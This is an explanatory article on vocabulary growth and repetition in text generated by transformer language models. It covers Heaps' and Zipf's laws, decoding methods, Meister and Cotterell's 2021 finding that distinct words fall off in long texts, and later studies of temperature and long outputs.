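# Why transformer language models repeat themselves in long texts: vocabulary growth and its fall-off

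## Counting distinct words, and how a language model writes text

Transformer language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They write text one small piece at a time, and over long stretches many of them start to repeat themselves. The crudest form is the loop, a span of text repeated verbatim many times in a row. In a session a Reddit user posted in 2025, Google's Gemini failed several times to fix a coding bug, printed a string of self-criticisms and then, as PC Gamer reported, wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behavior an "infinite looping bug" in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025). Other companies' models also loop. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found loops in 7% of the texts that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote from prose prompts and 16% of those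 it wrote from prompts for structured output.

A text can also run short of new words without repeating a sentence. This milder fault is hard to notice by reading and shows up only when the distinct words are counted. Clara Meister and Ryan Cotterell counted them in 2021 and found that model-generated text has about as many distinct words as human text at first, but fewer as the texts get longer.

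### Running words, types and tokens

The sentence "A rose is a rose is a rose" has eight running words, counting every occurrence, and three types, or distinct words: *a*, *rose* and *is*. Linguists call a running word a token, but in work on language models a token is the unit that the model reads and writes, either a whole word or a piece of one.

The vocabulary growth curve, or type-token curve, plots the number of types seen so far against the number of running words. For the rose sentence, it rises to three over the first three words and stays flat for the other five.

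What counts as one type is partly a matter of choice. *Random Sampling of the Zipf-Mandelbrot Distribution as a Representation of Vocabulary Growth* (Tunnicliffe and Hunter, 2022) treats "boy", "boys", "boy's" and "boys'" as four types. *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems* (Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues, 2026) puts everything in lower case and removes numbers and punctuation. Such choices shift the vocabulary growth curve, so a comparison of human and machine text is fair only if it processes both the same way.

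Over longer texts the curve roughly follows a power of the length:

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of running words, $V(n)$ is the number of types, and $K$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the text, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. This is Heaps' law, named after Harold Stanley Heaps, who set it out in 1978. Some linguists call it Herdan's law, after Gustav Herdan, who published it in 1960. In English, $K$ is usually between 10 and 100 and $\beta$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Tunnicliffe and Hunter fitted a $\beta$ of 0.574 to Edith Nesbit's *The Railway Children*, but 0.732 to *Ulysses*, which is full of words that Joyce made up.

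Take $K = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$. A text of 1,000 words then has 631 types and a text of 10,000 words has 2,512, so ten times the length brings only about four times the vocabulary. (The formula is an approximation and fails for very short texts. With these constants it gives more types than words for anything under 316 words.)

Each running word either adds one type or adds none. The slope of the curve is therefore the chance that the next word is new. Differentiating the formula gives

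$$V'(n) = K\beta n^{\beta-1} = \beta\,\frac{V(n)}{n},$$

which is 0.38 at 1,000 words and 0.15 at 10,000. In a real text one can estimate the slope by counting, as Mazzolini and colleagues did, how many new types the next hundred words bring.

Suppose a text starts repeating its last 20 words endlessly after word 1,000. The chance that the next word is new drops from 0.38 to zero, and the curve goes flat. By word 10,000, the text has repeated those 20 words 450 times and still has 631 types, whereas Heaps' law gives 2,512.

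With the milder fault, the curve keeps rising, but more slowly. If the chance of a new word were a quarter lower than normal at every point after word 1,000, the curve would reach 2,042 types at word 10,000, and a reader might notice nothing. But researchers usually average over many texts, which can hide the difference between the two faults. If one text in four loops from word 1,000 and the other three are normal, the mean at word 10,000 is also 2,042. An average curve below the human one could therefore come from a few texts that loop, a slightly lower rate of new words in all of them, or a mixture of the two.

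### Why the curve bends in human text too

Vocabulary growth slows because some words are far more common than others. Under Zipf's law, the word of rank $r$, counting from the most common, has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gives the exponent $\alpha$ as about 1. In Jerome K. Jerome's *Three Men in a Boat*, "the" occurs 3,635 times. An exponent of exactly 1 would give the second most common word about 1,800 occurrences and the hundredth about 36.

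Imagine making a "text" by drawing words at random from a bag, putting each one back after noting it down. Word $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of the bag. The chance that it has still not turned up after $n$ draws is $(1-f_i)^n$, so the expected number of types is

$$V(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-f_i)^n\right].$$

A word with a share of one in 20, about that of "the", is almost sure to turn up within the first hundred draws, and after that it can't add to the count of distinct words. A word with a share of one in 10,000 has a 1% chance of turning up in the first hundred draws, just under 10% in the first thousand and 63% in the first ten thousand. Growth soon depends on rarer and rarer words, so random drawing alone is enough to slow it.

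For Zipf exponents above 1, this sum grows roughly as $n^{1/\alpha}$ as long as the text is far from having used every available word, which is Heaps' law with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, derived the link without assuming any particular model of how text is produced. But when Tunnicliffe and Hunter measured $\alpha$ over the middle ranks of 300 texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, they found that $\beta$ was below $1/\alpha$ throughout. They point out that vocabulary growth depends on the rarest words, which the middle ranks do not represent.

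Nobody writes a book by drawing words from a bag, of course, and it is fair to ask whether the comparison holds. Font-Clos and Corral (2014), in *Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems*, tested it. If the words of a book stood in random order, a word that occurs $k$ times in the whole book would be missing from its first half with a probability of about $1/2^k$. The same reasoning works for any other fraction of the book, and adding up over all words predicts the entire growth curve from the word counts alone. The prediction fitted 28 books of about 28,000 to 147,000 words closely. (They had picked books whose word counts followed a power law, so the result may be less tidy elsewhere.)

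This is surprising because words in real books cluster. A name or technical term comes up many times in one chapter and then disappears. Font-Clos and Corral found that this clustering affects the second and later occurrences of a word, while first occurrences, the only ones that raise the curve, are spread almost as they would be at random. They also found that Heaps' law describes a single book only crudely. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the curves of real books bend below it. A straight line fits a collection of books better, with each book plotted as one point.

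All this assumes that the bag never runs out of new words. With a finite vocabulary, the curve must eventually level off, and it does so sooner for a smaller bag. For a pure Zipf distribution with exponent 1, the sum above gives about 590 types after 1,000 draws from a bag of 50,000 words, and about 510 from a bag of only the 10,000 most common. After 10,000 draws the figures are about 3,900 and 2,800, and after 100,000 draws about 19,700 and 8,600. The smaller bag's shortfall grows from 14% to 28% to 57%, although the way words are drawn never changes. A writer or model that uses common words properly but lacks rare ones will therefore look nearly normal in a short text and impoverished in a long one, even if it never loops or deteriorates as the text goes on.

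Human texts show only traces of such a ceiling. Tunnicliffe and Hunter fitted their 300 texts with and without a limit on vocabulary. The limit usually improved the fit, but a sizeable minority of texts fitted better without one. For *Three Men in a Boat*, the limit was about 19,600 types and cut the error by 27%. They regard the limit as a crude approximation of a gradual thinning-out of rare words, since English texts do not run out of vocabulary. They extrapolate that *Ulysses*, with 28,998 types, would have to be ten times longer for its vocabulary to match the word count of the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

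The sign of a fault is therefore a gap between generated text and human text of the same length, not a bend in the curve. Even then, one generated story that has fewer distinct words than one novel proves little, because books vary widely. Mazzolini and colleagues compared 3,034 Gutenberg books and found that the spread in vocabulary size grows in proportion to the average, so longer books are no more alike, in relative terms, than shorter ones. A sound comparison needs many generated texts and many human texts, all of the same kind.

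### From probabilities to text

A language model has a fixed list of tokens, typically tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token on the list. A decoding method, which is a rule outside the model, then picks one token. The program appends that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model supplies only the probabilities and never a "best" word. There are several decoding methods for choosing a token from these probabilities.

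Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and only five tokens can come next. The table's columns give each token's chance under four decoding methods.

| Next token | Pure sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.543 | 1 |
| mat | 0.25 | 0.181 | 0.272 | 0 |
| floor | 0.17 | 0.084 | 0.185 | 0 |
| roof | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
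| Entropy in bits | 1.80 | 1.16 | 1.44 | 0 |

Pure sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. Sampling with a temperature $T$ first raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likely tokens, while one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At $T = 2$, for example, "sofa" would fall to 0.35 and "moon" would rise to 0.09.

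Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. In the table, "sofa", "mat" and "floor" have a combined probability of 0.92, which is enough. Top-p sampling is the most common form of truncation, which means dropping unlikely tokens before the draw. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. It has no column in the table because it compares whole stretches of text.

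Programs often combine temperature with top-p, and the order can change how many candidates remain. According to Chen and Wang, the program llama.cpp truncates first by default, while the transformers library applies temperature first. With the numbers above, truncating first leaves three candidates. Applying a temperature of 0.5 first leaves two, because the probabilities of "sofa" and "mat" then add up to more than 0.9.

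Truncation is needed because pure sampling occasionally picks an absurd token. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text is practically certain to contain at least one, and everything after it has to continue from that mistake. Methods that favor high-probability text can instead get stuck repeating themselves. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue a made-up news story about unicorns in the Andes. The model got stuck on the name of a Mexican university with beam search and drifted into nonsense about talking Bolivian cattle with pure sampling. They introduced top-p sampling as a way between the two. Greedy decoding is also prone to loops, partly because a sentence that has already occurred becomes more likely to occur again,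 as Xu and colleagues found in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022).

According to Aboulalaâ, developers have since largely given up beam search for conversation and stories, and top-p has become the default in chat systems. In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey decoding methods and note that greedy decoding is still widely used.

The decoding method affects measured vocabulary growth. Top-p sampling excludes unlikely tokens, and rare words begin with unlikely tokens more often than common words do. A shortage of distinct words under top-p may therefore come from the sampling rule rather than the model. Only pure sampling produces texts that follow the model's own probabilities.

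### Entropy per step and log loss

The last row of the table gives the entropy of each distribution, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Entropy per step is the average entropy at a given position across many texts that the model has generated. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) plots it at each position for GPT-2 and for an older kind of network. Entropy per step rises as a text gets longer if the model becomes less certain of the next token, and falls if it becomes more certain.

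Log loss applies the same logarithm to text that people wrote. At each position, the loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the human author continued with "sofa", the loss is 1 bit; for "floor" it is 2.56 bits and for "moon" 5.06. With the probabilities in the top-p column, the loss for "moon" would be infinite, because top-p gives zero probability to a word that is an unusual but ordinary choice for a person.

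If people continued the cat sentence with exactly the frequencies in the first column, the average log loss would be 1.80 bits, the same as the entropy. If a model is as uncertain as it should be, its entropy on its own text equals its log loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that log loss stays roughly level, or falls slightly, from the start of a human text to its end, so it is a steady baseline for judging a model's entropy.

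Developers also use log loss to train a model, adjusting its internal numbers to minimize the loss across an enormous collection of text so that the model gives high probability to each next token. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Most chatbots then go through instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests instead of continuing a document. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, instruction tuning lowered a model's entropy and raised its log loss on human text. A base model's growth curve may therefore look quite different from that of a chatbot built from it.

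## The 2021 experiment that found the fall-off

Log loss on human text measures how well a language model predicts what people wrote, but not what the model's own texts are like. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, therefore had models write many texts and checked whether these had the same statistical regularities as human text. The regularities included vocabulary growth, the lengths of texts, and the share of stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of").

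### The models and their texts

All five models learned from English Wikipedia. Two were transformers, with 205 million and 315 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. When a transformer predicts the next token, it has direct access to every earlier token within a certain window. The other three models use earlier text in more limited ways. The convolutional network, which had 133 million parameters, works from a fixed stretch of recent tokens. The LSTM, an older design, had 59 million parameters. It reads one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a summary of fixed size. The trigram model, which is not a neural network, predicts the next word from only the previous two, using counts of three-word sequences in the training text.

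Meister and Cotterell generated one million texts for each combination of model and decoding method. The methods were pure sampling, top-p (nucleus) sampling and beam sampling. Beam sampling is a variant of beam search that randomly picks which partial texts to keep, instead of always keeping the most probable ones. A model ends a text by producing an end-of-text token, which it learned from the ends of the training documents.

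The human texts used for comparison averaged only 57 words, so a text of a few hundred words counts as long in this experiment. That is still far shorter than the novels researchers use to study Heaps' law.

### How they measured the difference

A million texts of different lengths give a spread of type counts at each length. One 100-word text may have 62 types and another 75. Meister and Cotterell needed a version of Heaps' law that covers this spread as well as the average, so they modeled the number of types as a Poisson process, the standard model for counting events that occur at random. Its rate is $\alpha t^{\beta}$, where $t$ is the length of the text. The probability that a text of length $t$ has exactly $u$ types is then

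$$P(U_t = u) = \frac{\lambda_t^{\,u}\, e^{-\lambda_t}}{u!}, \qquad \lambda_t = \alpha t^{\beta}.$$

The average, $\lambda_t$, follows Heaps' law, with $\alpha$ in place of $K$. This "rate" is the expected number of types in the text up to length $t$, not the chance that the next word is new. Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ means finding the values that make the observed counts most probable.

For the human texts, $\beta$ was 0.841, so doubling the length of a text multiplies its number of types by about 1.8. This exponent is well above the usual 0.4 to 0.6 for English, probably because the texts are short and most of the first few dozen words in any text are new.

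A fitted $\beta$ can easily miss a fall-off, though. Short texts dominate the fit because there are so many of them, so a model could have a normal $\beta$ even if its few long texts had too few types. Meister and Cotterell also compared the texts separately at each length, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Suppose that 30% of the human 100-word texts have 68 types or fewer, but 45% of the model's do. The gap at 68 types is 0.15. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest such gap at any number of types. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

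They measured the distance from the generated texts both to the fitted Poisson law and to human texts of the same length. The comparison with human texts is more useful, because the Poisson law does not describe even human text very well. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. If 57-word texts have 45 types on average, the formula gives a standard deviation of 6.7 and a chance of more than 3% that a text has more types than words, which is impossible. For long texts the Poisson law probably understates the spread, which it assumes grows only with the square root of the average. Mazzolini and colleagues found that in Gutenberg books the spread grows in proportion to the average.

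Meister and Cotterell found that the neural models' texts matched human text much more closely than they matched the theoretical laws. A large distance from the fitted law may therefore be due to a flaw in the law.

### The fall-off

Top-p sampling brought the type-token relationship closer to that of human text than pure sampling did, and the transformers with top-p sampling matched human text best. Their average number of types followed the human curve closely at first, but for both transformers it fell below the curve as the text grew longer.

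Meister and Cotterell linked the fall-off to language models' tendency to "babble repetitively", for which they cited three earlier works. They called it "seemingly specific to the transformer architecture".

But they also found that the distance from human text grew with length for every model. This is consistent with the claim about transformers, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance has no sign. It can be large whether a model's texts have too few types or too many, so another model's curve could move away from the human one without falling below it.

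The distance grows even for the trigram model, which cannot get worse as it writes. That model uses only the last two words to choose the next one, so its rule is the same at word 20 and at word 500. The growing distance is therefore not evidence that all the models get worse as they write.

One reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model's texts have 5% fewer types than human texts at every length, and that both follow Poisson distributions. Where human texts average 40 types, the model's average 38, and the difference is small compared with the spread. The distance is about 0.13. Where human texts average 400 types and the model's 380, the distance is about 0.39, although the shortfall is still 5%. (If the spread grew in proportion to the average, as it does in books, this effect would disappear.)

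Chance also increases the distance when there are few texts. Two groups of 5,000 texts from the same source would differ by roughly 0.02 on average, and two groups of 50 by roughly 0.17. The texts in the collection average 57 words, so few of them are long. The transformers' average curve is therefore better evidence for a fall-off than the growing distance, because the curve shows the direction of the difference.

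### Is it the architecture?

The transformers differed from the other networks in size as well as architecture. The smaller transformer had about one and a half times as many parameters as the convolutional network, and the larger one had more than five times as many as the LSTM.

The transformers were also much better at predicting text. Researchers often report log loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means the model does as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. The transformers had perplexities of 23.5 and 32.7 (4.6 and 5.0 bits), while the other two neural networks had perplexities of about 49 (5.6 bits).

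Better prediction alone could cause the fall-off. A weak model gives more probability to words that do not fit, and each time the sampler draws one of them, it is likely to be new to the text. These misplaced words may therefore keep a weak model's curve high. Holtzman and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2, whose pure samples slightly overused rare words. Top-p sampling removes many misplaced words, but also some rare words that fit. A good model produces fewer misplaced words to make up for that loss, so the shortage of distinct words becomes visible. The shortage would also grow with length, as it does when one draws words from a smaller vocabulary.

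If this is right, an LSTM with a perplexity of 23.5 would also show a fall-off. The experiment included no such LSTM, and no transformer with a perplexity as high as 49.

Vocabulary growth falls off in both transformers, although their perplexities are quite far apart, so the effect is not peculiar to one very good network. But both have much lower perplexity than the LSTM and the convolutional network, so the results fit a fall-off that appears only above a certain quality as well as they fit a difference in architecture. Separating these explanations would require training transformers and other networks in several sizes on the same text and comparing those with equal perplexity.

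It is still reasonable to suspect the architecture, because a transformer can directly access its own earlier words and copy them exactly, while an LSTM has only a summary of them. But the 2021 experiment did not test this explanation, so "seemingly" is about as strong a word as the data justify.

### The three works on babbling

The works that Meister and Cotterell cited for repetitive babbling might have supplied the missing comparison. None of them does.

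Holtzman and colleagues tested only GPT-2, a transformer, so they could not compare architectures. How often it looped depended on the decoding method. Among passages of up to 200 tokens, 74% of those from greedy decoding and 29% of those from ordinary beam search ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. The figure was 0.28% for human text and between 0.2% and 0.4% for pure sampling, top-p sampling and a randomized beam search. Meister and Cotterell used methods of these last three kinds. If their transformers behaved like GPT-2, verbatim loops would have been about as rare in most of their texts as in human writing. The fall-off would then have to come from something milder, or from loops in texts longer than 200 tokens.

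Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, studied a different problem, which is that beam search gives worse results when the number of partial texts it keeps (the beam width) grows past a certain point. They tested three tasks, which *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) lists as translation, image captioning and summarization. They found that a wide beam favors outputs that begin with very improbable tokens and continue with highly probable ones, because the probable tokens more than make up for the improbable opening in the total probability. When they stopped the search from taking such improbable steps, the loss of quality disappeared.

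Cohen and Beck's explanation depends on a search for the most probable output, but two of the three methods in the 2021 experiment involve no search. Their work may have seemed relevant because a loop also contains a long run of near-certain tokens.

The third work is close to evidence against babbling. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained translation models, including a German-English transformer trained on about 5.9 million sentence pairs. They compared human translations with the models' pure samples and with beam search output, measuring sentence length, word frequencies, pairs of neighboring words, and ordered pairs of words with other words between them. The pure samples resembled the human translations in most cases. Beam search output differed more from the human translations on nearly every measure and was usually too short.

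Eikema and Aziz conclude that one should not attribute faults to a model if they appear only when a program searches for its most probable output. That output can be very unusual for the model. For 8% to 46% of the held-out sentences, depending on the languages, the beam search translation never appeared in 1,000 pure samples.

The argument supports Meister and Cotterell's decision to sample. It doesn't support the idea that sampling makes transformers babble, but it isn't strong evidence against that idea either, because the system translates one sentence at a time and the source sentence limits what can come next. A model writing an encyclopedia article has no source text to limit what comes next or indicate when to stop.

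### Which texts become long

Another explanation is possible, though it is an inference that Meister and Cotterell did not test. Only texts that reach a given length contribute to the curve at that length. If repetition makes a model less likely to produce the end-of-text token, repetitive texts will continue after normal ones have stopped. They will then be over-represented among the long texts, and the average curve will fall even if nearly all the texts are normal.

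A small calculation shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose that 99% of a model's texts are normal and have a one in 57 chance of ending after each word, which gives them an average length of 57 words. The other 1% are repetitive from the start and have a one in 570 chance of ending after each word. The repetitive texts then make up about 5% of those that get past 100 words, 20% of those that get past 200 and 55% of those that get past 300. If a normal text has 180 types at 300 words and a repetitive one has 40, the average across the texts that reach that length is about 103.

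(This counts every text at each length it passes. If each text counts only once, at its full length, the effect comes later but is just as strong in the end. Repetitive texts are then 11% of those with exactly 300 words and 74% of those with exactly 500.)

In this example, 99 texts in 100 have nothing wrong with them, and no text gets worse as it goes on. The curve would still follow the human one at first and drop below it later, as it did in Meister and Cotterell's experiment. The ratio of ten between the two chances of stopping is made up, and a smaller ratio would give a weaker effect.

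There is good evidence that repetition delays the end of a text under greedy decoding. Welleck and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, gave models the first ten tokens of Wikipedia passages and counted how many continuations failed to end before a fixed limit. With a small GPT-2 that they had trained further on Wikipedia, 38% had not ended at 500 tokens. One of their LSTMs got stuck printing "The One" over and over.

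They also explain how a text can fail to end. If the end-of-text token always has at least some small probability $\xi$, then under pure sampling the chance that a text is still running after $t$ steps is at most

$$(1-\xi)^t,$$

which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Every text ends sooner or later. But greedy decoding and top-p sampling both exclude some tokens. If the end-of-text token is among them at every step, the text never ends, however long one waits. Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen even with a model whose pure samples always end.

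Their experiments also suggest that texts rarely fail to end under sampling. They trained LSTMs and a simpler kind of recurrent network, then generated texts of up to 1,500 tokens with them, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, about 1.5% of the LSTMs' texts and 12% of the simpler networks' texts failed to end. Under pure sampling, all of them ended. Top-p sampling left at most about 0.1% unfinished, even with $p$ at 0.2, a very strict setting. Typical values of $p$ are above 0.9 and exclude the end-of-text token far less often.

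For a selection effect, though, a text does not have to run forever. It only has to run on for longer than the others, and a text under pure sampling can do that if repetition lowers the probability of the end-of-text token without removing it. Welleck and colleagues did not measure this. (Their greedy results also show that recurrent networks get stuck, so endless repetition as such is not peculiar to transformers. The 38% for GPT-2 is not comparable with the figures for the other networks, because the training data and the length limit were different.)

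One result in the 2021 experiment fits a selection effect. Meister and Cotterell found that the LSTM's texts matched the human distribution of lengths surprisingly well. A model that produces about the right number of long texts is less likely to produce too many repetitive ones. If the transformers produced more overlong texts than the LSTM did, selection could make their curve fall but not the LSTM's. The cause would then be a difference in when the models stop, not in how many new words they use before that.

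Researchers could check this without training a model. They could remove every text that contains a verbatim loop and redraw the curve. If the fall-off disappeared, a minority of looping texts would be responsible for it. If it remained, they could compare the first 50 words of the texts that became long with the first 50 words of the rest. Fewer types in the long texts at that stage would point to selection, while a shortage that appeared only later would point to a change during writing.

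Meister and Cotterell also asked whether a model trained only on long documents becomes more likely to repeat itself than to stop. Such a model has had no examples of short texts ending, so when there is little left to add, the end-of-text token may still be improbable, and a sentence it has already written may be the most likely continuation. Their own experiment could not answer the question because their documents were short.

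Learning when to stop may also make a model worse at long outputs. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compares networks trained with and without an end-of-text token on three tasks. Both kinds had to keep generating until they reached the correct length. The networks trained with the token did worse on outputs longer than those in training, and their internal states tracked length in a way that did not carry over to greater lengths. This result concerns accuracy, not repetition, but it suggests that a model trained mostly on short documents could have trouble with long texts because of that training.

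Meister and Cotterell acknowledge that they used a single collection of texts in one language and did not vary the amount of training data. They also left to later work the question of how measures like theirs relate to perplexity. Perplexity is one of the main differences between their transformers and the networks that showed no fall-off.

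## Vocabulary growth measured in later models and longer texts

The 2021 experiment covered two small transformers and mostly short texts. Researchers have since counted distinct words in the output of larger models and in texts of tens of thousands of words, with seemingly contradictory results. Some generated texts stop gaining new words almost immediately, some gain them about as fast as human books do, and some collections of generated text gain them faster than the human originals. Most of the contradiction comes from differences in temperature, in whether the studies follow one long text or combine many short ones, and in how they treat strings that are not words.

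### Single texts of 24,000 tokens

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, had eleven base models write texts of at least 24,000 tokens, each in a single run. The models ranged from half a billion to 70 billion parameters and came from four publicly downloadable families, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Meta's Llama 3, IBM's Granite 3.1 and Mistral's Mixtral. Every text began from one random token, so no prompt supplied a topic or vocabulary. He generated 40 to 50 texts per model at each temperature, from 0.4 up to either 1.5 or 2.5, depending on the model, in steps of 0.1. He used no truncation, so the texts at temperature 1 are sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities.

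He counted distinct tokens instead of distinct words because at high temperatures the models write strings that can't be divided into words. He used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for every text. He first checked that tokens are a fair substitute for words in long literary and philosophical works written by humans in five languages, among them *Moby-Dick* and the *Critique of Pure Reason*. The Heaps exponent averaged 0.80 for tokens and 0.86 for words. The two vocabulary growth curves behaved alike up to about 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, the token curve flattens sooner, partly because a tokenizer has a finite list of tokens.

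At low temperatures, the generated texts soon degenerate and new tokens stop appearing. At somewhat higher temperatures, a text can recover, add some new tokens and degenerate again, so its vocabulary curve rises in steps. Near temperature 1, the curves of many base models have the same shape as those of human books. Above that, the models drift into gibberish. Smaller models can produce gibberish whose statistics Mikhaylovskiy could not distinguish from those of human text, so a text with a normal curve may still make no sense.

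### The ratio R and its human benchmark

Most of these curves are far from a power law, so a fitted exponent would mean little. Mikhaylovskiy instead uses a ratio $R$, the number of distinct tokens that first appear in the second half of a text divided by the number that first appear in the first half. (He describes the ratio the other way round, but his reported values make sense only in this order, since the first half of a book always adds more new tokens than the second.) A text that loops from the middle onward has an $R$ of zero.

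For a curve that does follow Heaps' law, $R$ depends only on the exponent:

$$R = \frac{V(n) - V(n/2)}{V(n/2)} = \frac{Kn^{\beta}}{K(n/2)^{\beta}} - 1 = 2^{\beta} - 1.$$

With the exponent of 0.80 that he fitted to human tokens, $R$ would be 0.74, but the average he measured in the same human works is only 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.05. That average corresponds to $\beta = \log_2 1.17$, or about 0.23. Both exponents can be right, because $R$ reflects only the last doubling of the text, while the fit also covers the steep early part. The difference between them shows that the token curve of a whole book is far from a straight line on logarithmic axes.

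$R$ therefore depends heavily on text length. If words are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 whose frequencies follow a pure Zipf distribution with exponent 1, $R$ is about 0.68 for a text of 24,000 draws, 0.33 for 400,000 and 0.20 for 800,000, even though the drawing method stays the same.

Mikhaylovskiy does not mention cutting the human works to 24,000 tokens. *Moby-Dick* has more than 200,000 words and *War and Peace* more than half a million. If he used whole books, he compared the second 12,000 tokens of a generated text with the second half of a book many times longer. The low human value suggests that he did, since even an exponent of 0.5, which is ordinary for English words, would give a human text an $R$ of 0.41.

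A model that reaches the human benchmark of 0.17 may therefore still use far fewer distinct tokens than human text of the same length. Suppose that a person and a model have used equally many distinct tokens after 12,000 tokens, and that $R$ is 0.41 for the person and 0.17 for the model. After 24,000 tokens, the model has used 17% fewer distinct tokens than the person. Its vocabulary growth would show the same kind of fall-off as in 2021, yet it would meet the human benchmark. Cutting the books to 24,000 tokens and computing $R$ again would show whether the benchmark is too low for texts of that length.

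Even with a better benchmark, $R$ would not measure the level of the curve, because a text with half the vocabulary of another at every length has the same $R$. Averaging $R$ across texts also hides loops, as averaging ordinary growth curves does. If a third of the texts looped from the halfway point and the rest had an $R$ of about 0.25, the mean would be 0.17.

### Temperature, size, tuning and prompts

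For all the Qwen and Granite models and the smallest Llama, $R$ has a clear peak at temperature 1, at about the value for human books. The position and height of the peak do not depend on the number of parameters, although the largest Qwen model has 65 times as many as the smallest. The three larger Llamas have a flatter peak around temperature 2 and stay below the book value. Mixtral has a faint peak at temperature 1, well above the book value. If the book value comes from whole books, Mixtral may be closer to human text of the same length than the models that appear to match that value.

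$R$ falls on both sides of the peak, for opposite reasons. At low temperatures, the second half of a text repeats the first. At high temperatures, the gibberish also mostly reuses tokens, but its vocabulary may still be large. If a text drew at random from 10,000 equally likely tokens, the first 12,000 draws would include about 7,000 of them, and the next 12,000 would add only about 2,100 more. $R$ would be 0.30 because the first half had already used most of the available tokens.

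Mikhaylovskiy also measured how closely the token frequencies in each text follow Zipf's law. The fit was best at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.2 for most models and between 1.3 and 1.5 for the three larger Llamas. So by both measures the best temperature for most base models is near 1, but for the larger Llamas it depends on the measure.

Instruction tuning usually moves the peak of $R$ to a higher temperature. The shift is small for Mixtral and Granite but large for the Qwen models, whose peak also becomes lower and less distinct. The Llama with 3 billion parameters is an exception, with a higher peak at a lower temperature after tuning. Mikhaylovskiy attributes the general shift to narrower probability distributions after tuning, which agrees with the drop in entropy that Cao and colleagues measured. A tuned model at temperature 1 behaves somewhat like its base model at a lower temperature.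 A chatbot may not have a human-like curve even if its base model does.

Mikhaylovskiy also gave models of under 3 billion parameters a 2,000-token passage from *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* to continue, and generated 20 texts with each. The passage hardly changed how well the texts followed Zipf's law, though the fit was somewhat better at low temperatures. It affected $R$ more. At low temperatures some models produced no tokens that weren't already in the passage, because its vocabulary was richer than that of anything they added, and the peaks in $R$ generally moved to higher temperatures. His summary that the best temperature does not depend on the prompt therefore holds for Zipf's law but not for vocabulary growth.

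These experiments did not test top-p sampling, the decoding method that Meister and Cotterell found closest to human text. Most chat systems exclude low-probability tokens, as top-p does, so the results describe text sampled from the models' probabilities at different temperatures, not the text a user would normally see.

### A threshold between repetition and gibberish

Mikhaylovskiy interprets the peaks as signs of a phase transition, an abrupt change in the overall behavior of a system when some setting passes a critical value. A magnet, for instance, loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) had argued for such a transition in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*.

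They generated 10,000 texts at each temperature and length, without truncation, using Pythia, a family of base models trained on English text. They mainly used a version with 160 million parameters. They then replaced every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and measured correlations between positions to test whether a proper noun at one position makes a proper noun more likely at a distant position.

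At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levels off at a positive value however far apart the positions are. Repetitive texts have this property because a text that keeps repeating a phrase full of names still has names a thousand words later. At a temperature of 1.6, the correlation quickly fades to zero. At 1, it fades slowly, roughly as the distance to the power of −0.2, and human text shows a similar decline. The sum of the correlations over a whole text grows in proportion to its length at temperatures below 1, but levels off at temperatures above 1. Larger Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and models of five other languages behaved the same way.

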